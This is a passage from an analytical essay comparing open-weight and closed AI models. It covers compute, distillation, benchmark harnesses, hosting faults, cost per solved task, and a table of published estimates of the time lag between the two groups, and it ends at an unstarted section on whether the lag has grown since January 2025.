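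Whichever growth rate is right, a compute-equivalent gap calculated from the time lag contains no new evidence about ability. If benchmark-targeting makes an eight-month lag look like four months, the gap at 15-fold annual growth will be calculated as 2.5-fold instead of 6.1-fold.

Newer methods also can't fully explain how Kimi K2.5 scored nearly as well as GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. Kimi came out 5.7 months later. Over that period, threefold annual progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.7, and even 60-fold annual progress would reduce it by only a factor of 7. Kimi's slightly lower score, error in the estimate for GPT-5, and training that these figures leave out could account for some of the rest.

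### Reinforcement learning and extra data

The formula above covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not reinforcement learning, in which the model also generates the attempts it learns from. Epoch AI lists 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's reasoning version of K2, about 40% more than the formula gives for K2. The difference may be an allowance for later training.

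Pre-training figures could omit more compute for newer models. Moonshot used 51 million small virtual machines for K3's reinforcement learning on agentic tasks, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The number of machines can't be converted to FLOP without knowing how much text the model produced in them. If closed developers spent a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning than open-weight developers did, pre-training figures would understate their lead.

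Developers also differ in how they divide pre-training compute between model size and data. Epoch AI found that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models were trained on 20 times as much data per parameter as is optimal under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 guide to getting the best performance from a fixed amount of training compute. Kimi K2 was trained on about 480 tokens per active parameter.

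A smaller model trained on extra data is cheaper to run, but it needs more training compute to reach the same ability. So the low training compute of open-weight models doesn't show that their developers used as little as possible to reach a given score. Closed developers may make the same trade-off, which would reduce its effect on the comparison.

### Experiments and failed runs

A model's training compute also excludes the experiments and abandoned runs that came before it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares spending on final training runs with spending on that earlier work at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI).

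For the Chinese companies, Epoch AI matched reported spending with models released one quarter later, because developers spend the money months before a release. For example, it matched MiniMax's spending from the last quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 with the models MiniMax released in 2025. Epoch AI then converted those models' training compute from FLOP into dollars. The timing is approximate, but *Keeping up with the GPTs* also finds that experiments cost more than final runs.

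The gap in total compute may therefore be quite different from the gap in training compute between two finished models. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Open-weight developers can avoid some research costs by copying what others have shown to work. *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The team's model scored 80.3% on one measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, using an estimated half of the compute. But closed developers can also copy published work and read open-weight developers' technical reports. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, doubts that copying helps open-weight developers enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

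### Distillation

Distillation complicates the comparison further. A student model learns from a stronger model's outputs, but the student's compute total includes none of the compute that the stronger model's developer used to produce them.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with the model. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens. Training a model of Kimi K2's size on them would take:

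6 × 32 billion × 100 billion = 1.9 × 10²² FLOP

That is less than 1% of K2's pre-training compute. Distillation can evidently have a large effect with much less data, since DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to teach R1's skills to smaller models.

The compute saved by distillation depends on the benchmark. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on GPQA Diamond but more than a hundredfold on MATH. The saving also varied with the size of the student model.

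| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored almost as high as its teacher, R1, on MATH but 22 points lower on the science questions. Judging the student by MATH alone would greatly exaggerate how much of R1's ability it had acquired.

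There is less evidence on broader abilities. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most sixfold. OpenAI's mini models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, judging by their speed. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though differences on harder tasks tend not to show up in votes.

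From this, Ho weakly guesses that distillation can make up for several-fold less compute, but not for a tenfold gap. A several-fold reduction would explain much of the contrast between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 if Moonshot did distil from a strong closed model. He also warns that developers may have tuned distilled models to particular benchmarks, which would inflate their scores and make the reduction look larger than it is.

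Distillation also makes it unclear what "with its methods unchanged" means in the definition of the compute-equivalent gap. Suppose an open-weight developer reaches a certain level with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by training on a closed model's outputs, and would have needed 15 × 10²⁴ without them. If the formula gives a gap of three, the developer should be able to reach the frontier with 15 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That might be enough if it can train on the outputs of a stronger closed model. If developers keep all stronger models private, it might need as much as 45 × 10²⁴.

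## What changes when set-up and cost are held equal?

A developer pays for training compute once, but running the finished model costs money every time. A model's score depends partly on the harness, reasoning effort and token limit that testers choose. For an open-weight model, they must also choose whose servers to run it on.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense the conversation when it gets too long. The table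 gives the scores and the cost of each run, to the nearest $100, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Cost | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,300 | 98.4% | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,100 | 98.4% | $19,300 |
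| Low | 17.5% | $38,200 | 98.0% | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,800 | 96.7% | $23,500 |

Changing the harness raised Astra's best score by 37 points and made the run cheaper. Scores at different effort settings differ by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by about three in the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in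 higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's test of Astra supports its explanation.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses makes progress look much faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, a gain of 55 points rather than 92.

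A tester who ran an open-weight model in the Standard harness and compared its score with Astra's 99.9% would make the same mistake and exaggerate the lag. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair comparison between developers, and the Provider Adapter a test of what a model can do with the features built for it. A similar adapter should be possible for an open-weight model, since whoever runs the model can store all of its reasoning. CAISI preserved DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning when it evaluated the model, as DeepSeek recommends.

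Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A tester who chose a harness for each model separately could therefore change the gap between them by as much as 26 points. Using one harness for both avoids this, although it may still suit one model better than the other.

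Raising the token limit does not always change the measured lag. When AISI raised its limit on narrow cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full suite of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. However, AISI did not tune its set-up for open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

### When the host is at fault

Anyone with the hardware can offer an open-weight model as a service, and many companies do. They may sell it under the same name but with different context limits and levels of quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of such services, concludes that the model's name alone does not identify what a customer is using.

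*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 32 times on each host, using the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3%. Amazon had 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure had 80%, and CompactifAI, a company that sells heavily compressed models, had 36.7%. Azure was running old software that ignored the effort setting, so every request got medium effort instead of high. Azure fixed the fault within days, and its score rose to 93.3%.

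Epoch AI found other faults when it ran several open-weight models through different hosts. Some hosts returned empty or unfinished answers. Others cut answers off below the length they advertised, and a few had limits too low for the test. For example, gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens on GPQA Diamond, which some hosts don't allow. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment. It normally avoids doing that in its published scores, so the differences between hosts overstate the error in those scores.

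Even a careful host has to choose an inference engine, the software that runs the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compares the scores of five small open-weight models in five engines and a reference implementation, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. The largest difference was on an arithmetic test, where a distilled DeepSeek model scored 78.5% in the reference implementation and 61.9% in the engine Ollama. Across the 20 combinations of model and test, the median difference between the best and worst scores was about three points. The models usually ranked in the same order, but two with similar scores swapped places on GPQA Diamond.

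Faulty hosting mostly lengthens the measured lag, because closed models usually run on servers that their developers control or supervise. In the invented example with five models, Open-2 scores 66 on 1 December and is three months behind. If a bad host lowered that score by seven points, to 59, Open-2 would match only Closed-2, from 1 April, and the lag would be eight months. The effect on a broad index is usually smoother. If the tests have a slope of 0.1, losing five percentage points on every test would lower a model's ECI by about two points. At 14 points a year, that is a little under two months.

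The newest models are most at risk of being underrated because of poor hosting. Epoch AI found that hosts served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3, and testers are usually under pressure to publish a score soon after a model's release.

### How testers check the set-up

CAISI ran V4 Pro itself, on rented graphics processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings, rather than through an outside host. The GPQA Diamond score it measured matched DeepSeek's, but that doesn't rule out faults in tool use. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces failed tool calls by Kimi K2 to its chat template, which turns a conversation and a list of tools into text for the model. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, says it found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts, so it published tests covering settings, images, long answers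 and tool calls. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an index that makes a similar comparison from outside, between each host and Artificial Analysis's own installation of the official weights. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* gives equal weight to 500 tool-use tasks, 250 difficult questions and 25 questions about long documents. A tester who can't afford to run a large model could use the index to pick a host.

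Testers who want to keep their questions private can't use the model developer's own service, which is often the most reliable host. *How far behind are open models*, the WeirdML team's comparison of private and public tests, reports that METR, Epoch AI and the WeirdML team choose their outside hosts carefully.

Cloutier and colleagues ran each open-weight model on software from its release period, which is a fair way to measure what people could use at the time. But if the software's developers later fix a bug, the same weights will score higher, so a lag measured with the old software will include the bug's effect.

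### What a solved task costs

Open-weight models usually have low prices per token, but a model with a low price can still be expensive if it uses many tokens or often fails. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, combine the three quantities:

cost per correct answer = price per token × tokens per attempt / share answered correctly

Suppose an open-weight model costs $1 per million tokens, uses 300,000 tokens per attempt and solves 40% of tasks. Each attempt costs $0.30 and each solved task costs $0.75. A closed model costs $5 per million tokens, uses 80,000 tokens per attempt and solves 80% of tasks. Each attempt costs $0.40 and each solved task costs $0.50. The open-weight model therefore costs 50% more per solved task, even though its price per token is one-fifth of the closed model's.

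The price per token is itself an average. Services charge separately for new input, output and cached input, which is text the service has already processed earlier in the conversation. CAISI used these prices per million tokens:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

For a task with a million input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, V4 Pro costs 26 cents and GPT-5.4 mini costs 23 cents if 90% of the input is cached. If 98% is cached, V4 Pro costs 12 cents and GPT-5.4 mini costs 18 cents. Long tasks with tools resend the same conversation many times, so V4 Pro's prices suit them well.

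### Is DeepSeek V4 Pro 45 times cheaper or 41% dearer?

CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability and price to compare with V4 Pro. It ruled out models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left, and its overall rating was close to V4 Pro's. CAISI then compared the two models' average cost on tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI left out PortBench, because its cost method doesn't yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run.

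Comparing costs only on tasks that both models solve ensures that they have done the same work, but it leaves out the money each model spends on failures, which Gao and colleagues' formula includes. CAISI filtered on price per token, which could have excluded an American model that costs more per token but needs far fewer tokens to finish a task.

AISI compared each open-weight model with the closed model it matched in cyber skill. The task figures cover only tasks that both models solved every time, and the run figures are for 100 million tokens on a simulated network.

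| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task: Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Task: Claude Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |
| Run: Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 | $46 | 1.8 |
| Run: Claude Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro | $85 | $1.19 | 71 |

All the runs use the same number of tokens, so their ratios mainly reflect price. V4 Pro's advantage is smaller per task than per run, which suggests that it needed more tokens than Opus 4.5 to solve the same tasks. GLM-5.2 probably needed fewer tokens than Opus 4.6. These inferences are rough because the mix of cached and new tokens could differ between tasks and runs.

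V4 Pro looks 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 in AISI's comparison, and up to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini in CAISI's. The tests and DeepSeek's prices changed between the two comparisons, but much of the difference must come from the choice of closed model. Opus 4.5 was a large, expensive model from November 2025, while OpenAI sells GPT-5.4 mini as a cheap one.

Comparing an open-weight model with an older closed one also ignores how quickly prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. At that rate, the price would have fallen by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 in the four months between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. If closed models followed this trend, a new closed model as good as Opus 4.6 would have cost only slightly more per task than GLM-5.2. But V4 Pro would still have been far cheaper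 than a new equivalent of Opus 4.5.

Price comparisons can also leave out differences in ability. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) described Kimi K2.6, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and V4 Pro as comparable to the leading closed models at between a sixth and half of the price, but all three scored six to eight points below GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's own index.

### The lag at a fixed budget

The time lag can take cost into account if the comparison includes only models that a buyer can afford:

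1. Record the score and cost per task of every model, at every effort setting.
2. Choose a budget, b, and drop every result that costs more.
3. Find the best remaining open-weight score, O(t, b), and the best remaining closed score, C(t, b), on each date.
4. Count back from today to the first date on which a closed model reached the open-weight score within the same budget.

L(t, b) = t − T, where T is the earliest date on which C(T, b) ≥ O(t, b)

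Some of the data already exist. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost and connects the points for each model's effort settings, and Artificial Analysis publishes an average cost per task for its Intelligence Index. The table uses the Intelligence Index as it stood in June and July 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 5 come from *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*.

| Model | Weights | Score | Cost per task |
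| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 51 | $0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | Open, promised by the end of July | 57 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 59 | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 56 | $1.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 61 | $2.03 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 60 | $2.75 |

Kimi K3, the best open-weight model here, scored 57. With no limit on cost, the first closed model to score at least that was Claude Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis had listed by 16 June. The lag on 31 July was therefore at least 45 days.

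With a limit of $1.50 per task, Fable 5 is too expensive, and GPT-5.6 Sol is the first closed model to match the open-weight model. Sol wasn't among the leading models on 16 June but was on the index by 17 July, so the lag is between 14 and 45 days. With a limit of $1.00, no closed model in the table qualifies, and the open-weight model leads.

That lead is fragile, because Sol costs only ten cents more than Kimi. The table has one effort setting for each model, and Sol might still score 57 at a lower setting that costs less than a dollar, which would remove the open-weight lead. A proper estimate needs results at every effort setting, including those of older closed models at the prices their developers charged at the time.

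The example still shows how open-weight models can have a lower top score than closed models but lead on a small budget. A buyer with $3 to spend per task can get a score of 61 from a closed model, while no open-weight model in the table scores above 57. At lower budgets, the strongest closed models are too expensive. Many hosts can sell the same open-weight model, so competition should push its price towards the cost of running it, while a closed developer can charge more for a model that nobody else offers.

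Closed developers also sell small, cheap models, so an open-weight lead at low cost isn't guaranteed. In July, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.21 per task, Muse Spark 1.1 at $0.26 and Grok 4.5 at $0.31, all cheaper than GLM-5.2. A few weeks later, DeepSeek released V4 Flash 0731 at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. Willison (2026) thought it might be the best value available. The leader at a given low budget can evidently change within weeks, so an estimate of the gap at equal cost needs an exact date.

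The choice of harness affects the result too. With a budget of $20,000 for all of ARC-AGI-3, Astra scores 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. It has no result in the Standard harness, because the cheapest run there cost about $26,100.

### Can list prices be trusted?

Nearly all of these comparisons use advertised prices, which may differ from the cost of running the models. A company might sell below cost to win customers, or charge well above it because it has no close rival. Prices also change. AISI gives a cost of $1.19 for a run of 100 million V4 Pro tokens. At the price CAISI had used a few months earlier, those tokens would have cost at least $1.45, even if every one had been cached input. DeepSeek must have been charging less by the time of AISI's run, although the model's ability and the computing it required could have stayed the same.

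List prices are the right measure for a customer choosing a service today, but they are less useful for comparing how efficiently developers' models run. Gao and colleagues suggest counting the energy used per correct answer, but they have to estimate that energy from public hardware information because companies don't let outsiders measure it.

AISI cautions that the real costs may vary because it used the developers' advertised prices for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro but ran both models elsewhere. CAISI similarly ran V4 Pro on rented processors but calculated costs from DeepSeek's prices. Someone who rents processors also pays for idle hours, which could make an open-weight model more expensive than its list price suggests. A large organisation that keeps its processors busy might pay less.

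Combining prices and scores from different hosts can also be misleading. Artificial Analysis says hosts trade accuracy for speed and lower cost. If an analyst pairs the most accurate host's score with the cheapest host's price, no host offers that combination.

### What fits on one graphics card?

Limiting the hardware that models can run on avoids most of these problems with prices. In August 2025, Epoch AI looked at open-weight models small enough to run on a single top-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which it said cost under $2,500. These models matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

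Epoch AI's data allow a check of one case. Alibaba released an updated version of Qwen3 30B-A3B on 29 July 2025. The table shows how much earlier the first closed model in the data with at least the same score was released.

| Test | Qwen3 30B-A3B | First closed match | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 71 | o1, 75 | 7.8 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 81 | o1, 84 | 7.8 months |
| Arena votes | 1,382 | o1, 1,398 | 7.8 months |
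| Intelligence Index | 53 | o3-mini, 55 | 5.9 months |

Three of the four results depend on the release date of o1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Still, it suggests that the size limit added a few months to the lag. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models of any size was about three months at that time, though Epoch used a different index and matching rule.

The hardware limit applies only to the open-weight side. Nobody can download o1, so the comparison is between a model on a home computer and a closed model running in a data centre. This suits questions about what people can run privately, but it doesn't measure which group makes better small models.

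Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Limited memory could lengthen the lag further. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter, but the RTX 5090 has 32 GB. An owner of the card would have to run a quantised version, which might score lower than the published figures.

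Epoch AI had listed no update to this estimate by late November 2026. Small models have improved since the estimate was made. In August 2026, Willison called Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing", comparing it with models many times its size. A new estimate would need to compare the scores of a Qwen 3.8 27B version that fits on the card with those of closed models whose release dates are known.

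## Why do published estimates range from two months to more than a year?

When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it was 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count and about 16 months behind by Epoch AI's. Raschka counted back from Llama's release, while Epoch AI counted forward from the release of GPT-4, which Llama had just overtaken. Both figures can be right because they answer different questions, and that difference accounts for most of the range in published estimates for this model.

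### Where the remaining figures come from

A comparison that Epoch AI last updated in February 2025 gives a score gap instead of a time lag. OpenAI's o1 led Microsoft's Phi-4, which Epoch AI called the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 29 on MATH Level 5. But DeepSeek's R1, released in January, had already closed most of the GPQA Diamond gap. It scored 71.5% by DeepSeek's own figures, about 4 points below o1.

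The scores behind that comparison also show how measurement error affects the estimated lag. Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% on GPQA Diamond, give or take 3 points. The first closed model to score higher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 33 days before Llama, which gives a lag of 33 days. But Claude 3 Opus had scored 48%, which is within the error, and counting from its release gives a lag of 4.6 months.

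AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, puts the gap at four to eight months, counted from a closed model's release to the first open model that matches it. The four-month figure comes from version 2.2 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the eight-month figure, which AISI calls an upper bound, comes from METR's time horizons. The eight months could reflect the gap between o1 and gpt-oss-120b, which in August 2025 became the first open-weight model in METR's results with a longer horizon than o1, then about eight months old. Counting instead from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next model above gpt-oss-120b, gives five months.

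AISI suggests that its figures may differ because developers behind the frontier optimise more for mainstream benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks. The four-month figure may also be too short, because some closed models on AISI's chart had not yet been matched by any open model, so the final length of those gaps could not be counted.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months in its September edition, based on trend lines that Mozilla fitted to METR's data. The closed models' time horizon doubles every 5.5 months on that fit, and the lag implies that closed models can finish tasks 1.74 times as long:

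5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

If the comparison is with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon Mozilla gives as about 12 hours, the best open-weight model's horizon would be about seven hours. METR's tracker had no such result. Its newest open-weight model in August was still Kimi K2 Thinking, at 58 minutes on the older suite. Mozilla must therefore have estimated the open-weight horizon from another source. It lists Epoch AI among its sources, so the close agreement with Epoch AI's four months is weak confirmation. The lag also depends on the doubling time used. At the 89 days that METR found for the period since 2024, a 1.74-fold difference is a lag of only 2.3 months.

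Mozilla also has an interest in the result because it advocates for open models. Its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The same article notes that the lag applies to models running on hosted services. The best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor was 23 points below. A later Tom's Hardware article gives Mozilla's September estimate as "three to six months", which is less precise than Mozilla's own figure of 4.4 months.

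Mozilla's July edition used a different measure. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* describes the result as a gap of 3.3 percentage points across leading benchmarks. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) identifies the data as Chatbot Arena ratings. The 3.3% is therefore a percentage of a rating, like Stanford HAI's 3.4%, not a difference in test scores.

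Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test used 60 photographs from three IKEA builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or about five points a month, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If each photograph counts as one question, a score near 50% has a sampling error of about 6.5 points, enough to shift the estimated lag by more than a month.

The chart by yaroslavvb scores all models, old and new, on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. Its widest gap is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), which it matches with Claude 3 Opus. DeepSeek-V3 was about six months behind on METR's time horizons and three and a half on the ECI. Older models' scores on the Intelligence Index are noisy. For example, the index ranked Solar Mini, from early 2024, above stronger open-weight models of the time, and yaroslavvb removed it from the chart by hand.

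### The estimates side by side

In the table, "first open match" means counting from a closed model's release until an open-weight model reaches its score. "Next above" means counting back from an open-weight model to the first closed model that scored at least as high. "Level" means the testers judged two models' results to be similar.

| Published by | Period or models | Measure | Tests | Matching rule | Result |
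| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, November 2024 | Models since 2018 | Several benchmarks | Mostly public | First open match | About 12 months; 5–22 by task |
| Epoch AI, February 2025 | o1 and Phi-4 | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 | Public | None (score gap) | 20 and 29 points |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit on a gaming card | Four measures | Mostly public | Level | 6–12 months |
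| *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, about August 2025 | June 2023 to about August 2025 | WeirdML | Private | First open match | Over 12 months for GPT-4; o1 unmatched after 11 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | Mostly public | First open match, averaged over scores | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | To about September 2025 | Intelligence Index v2.2 | Mostly public | First open match | 4 months |
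| AISI, December 2025 | To about September 2025 | METR time horizons | Private | First open match | At most 8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | GLM-5 | Cyber time horizons | Unclear | Unclear | 5.7 months |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4 Pro | Reasoning tests | Mostly public | Level | 3–6 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks | Mixed | Level; trend lines | 8 months |
| WeirdML team, May 2026 | Recent gaps | Eight benchmarks | Private | First open match | 8–10 months |
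| WeirdML team, May 2026 | Recent gaps | Nine benchmarks | Public | First open match | 4–6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | January to May 2026 | ECI | Mostly public | Closed model not significantly better | 4 months; 6 if the open score must be higher |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | 23 record-setting open-weight models | Intelligence Index v4.1 | Mixed | Next above | 2.2–9.8 months; latest 3.4 |
| Dborin, June 2026 | To June 2026 | 18 Artificial Analysis measures | Mixed | Backward-looking | Just under 5 months |
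| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks and ranges | In-house | Level | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July and September 2026 | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | General and cyber ratings | Mixed | Level | 6 months overall (GLM-5.2); 4 in cyber |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Three eras of models | Tests chosen for each era | Mostly public | First open match | About 17, 8.5 and 4.8–6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | To 1 September 2026 | METR time horizons | Private | Fitted trends | 4.4 months |
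| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Ten months of models | Furniture assembly | Unclear | Unclear | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | Mixed | Level | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | May 2024 to December 2026 | Progress Index | Unclear | Next above | 64–175 days at release |

In the table, every finished lag of more than a year starts from a closed model released in 2023 or earlier. For open-weight models released in 2026, the estimates range from about two to ten months. Arena's text ratings, which are not in the table, are an exception because they still implied a lag of at least nine and a half months in November 2026.

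### What evidence is there for 2023?

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who tested the 2023 models later, sometimes on benchmarks that were too hard for them. On GPQA Diamond, which gives four options per question, Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, scored 25%, the same as guessing, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%, give or take 3 points. RedMonk uses the easier GSM8K, on which a 7-billion-parameter Llama from July 2023 scored 15%, but a model that small is weak evidence about the best open-weight models of the time.

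The ECI is more useful because it links old and new models through tests of different difficulty. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Falcon-40B, an open-weight model from May 2023, scores 22 points below the original GPT-4, and Llama 2 70B scores about 12 points below it. GPT-4 was four months old when Llama 2 came out, so Llama 2 was at least four months behind, and more if an older closed model had already reached Llama 2's level.

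The wait for an open-weight model as good as GPT-4 was much longer. On WeirdML, Llama 3.1 405B took just over 13 months. The WeirdML post counts from June 2023, the date of the first available version of GPT-4 that could handle the benchmark's long inputs. Counting from GPT-4's original release in March gives 16 months, the same lag Epoch AI's study found for these two models. The two estimates therefore largely measure the same event, and they don't show that a lag of more than a year was normal.

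The main evidence collected at the time is Arena votes, which put GPT-4 far ahead of the best open-weight model in May 2023. That lead can't be converted to months without a record of closed models' ratings from before GPT-4.

### One model, five lags

Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag range from two to eight months. All of them count from its release in April 2026, so none of the difference comes from comparing release-day lags with average lags.

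| Based on | Tests | Closed match | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's scores, as CAISI read them | 22 tests | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| yaroslavvb's chart | Intelligence Index v4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's narrow tasks | Cyber skills | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Long cyberattacks | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 7 months or more |
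| CAISI's rating | Nine benchmarks in five domains | GPT-5 | 8 months |

The first two rows agree, even though DeepSeek supplied the scores for one and Artificial Analysis supplied them for the other. So flattering scores from DeepSeek can't be the main reason for the short lag.

The 2.2-month estimate may be somewhat short because of yaroslavvb's matching rule. The rule matches V4 Pro to Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February, because no earlier closed model in the data had reached V4 Pro's score. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 12 days earlier. If Opus scored only slightly lower than V4 Pro, counting them as equal would give a lag of 2.6 months.

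The estimates of about two months and five months differ mainly because they rely on different tests. AISI measured only cyber skill, where V4 Pro is relatively weak.

AISI's two results are the clearest evidence that task length matters, because the same institute tested the same model on the same kind of skill. The estimated lag was at least two months longer for whole attacks than for narrow tasks. Task length might not explain all of the difference, because the token limits also differed and AISI has few simulated networks.

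CAISI covered more skills than AISI but estimated a longer lag of eight months, mainly because V4 Pro was far behind on three tests that carry half of the weight. On the other tests, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6, which would put the lag close to two and a half months. The set-up and the estimated cyber score could account for up to two of the eight months.

The choice of comparison group matters little for V4 Pro, because the model is Chinese and open-weight and all the closed models in the table are American.

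Estimates for GLM-5.2 vary in a similar way. According to Tom's Hardware, it came within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with every model run in the same harness. Opus 4.7 was then about two months old. GLM-5.2's lag was 3.4 months on the Intelligence Index, four months on AISI's narrow tasks, six in CAISI's overall rating and just under seven on AISI's simulated networks. The spread for V4 Pro is therefore less likely to be peculiar to that model.

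### Has the lag grown since January 2025?

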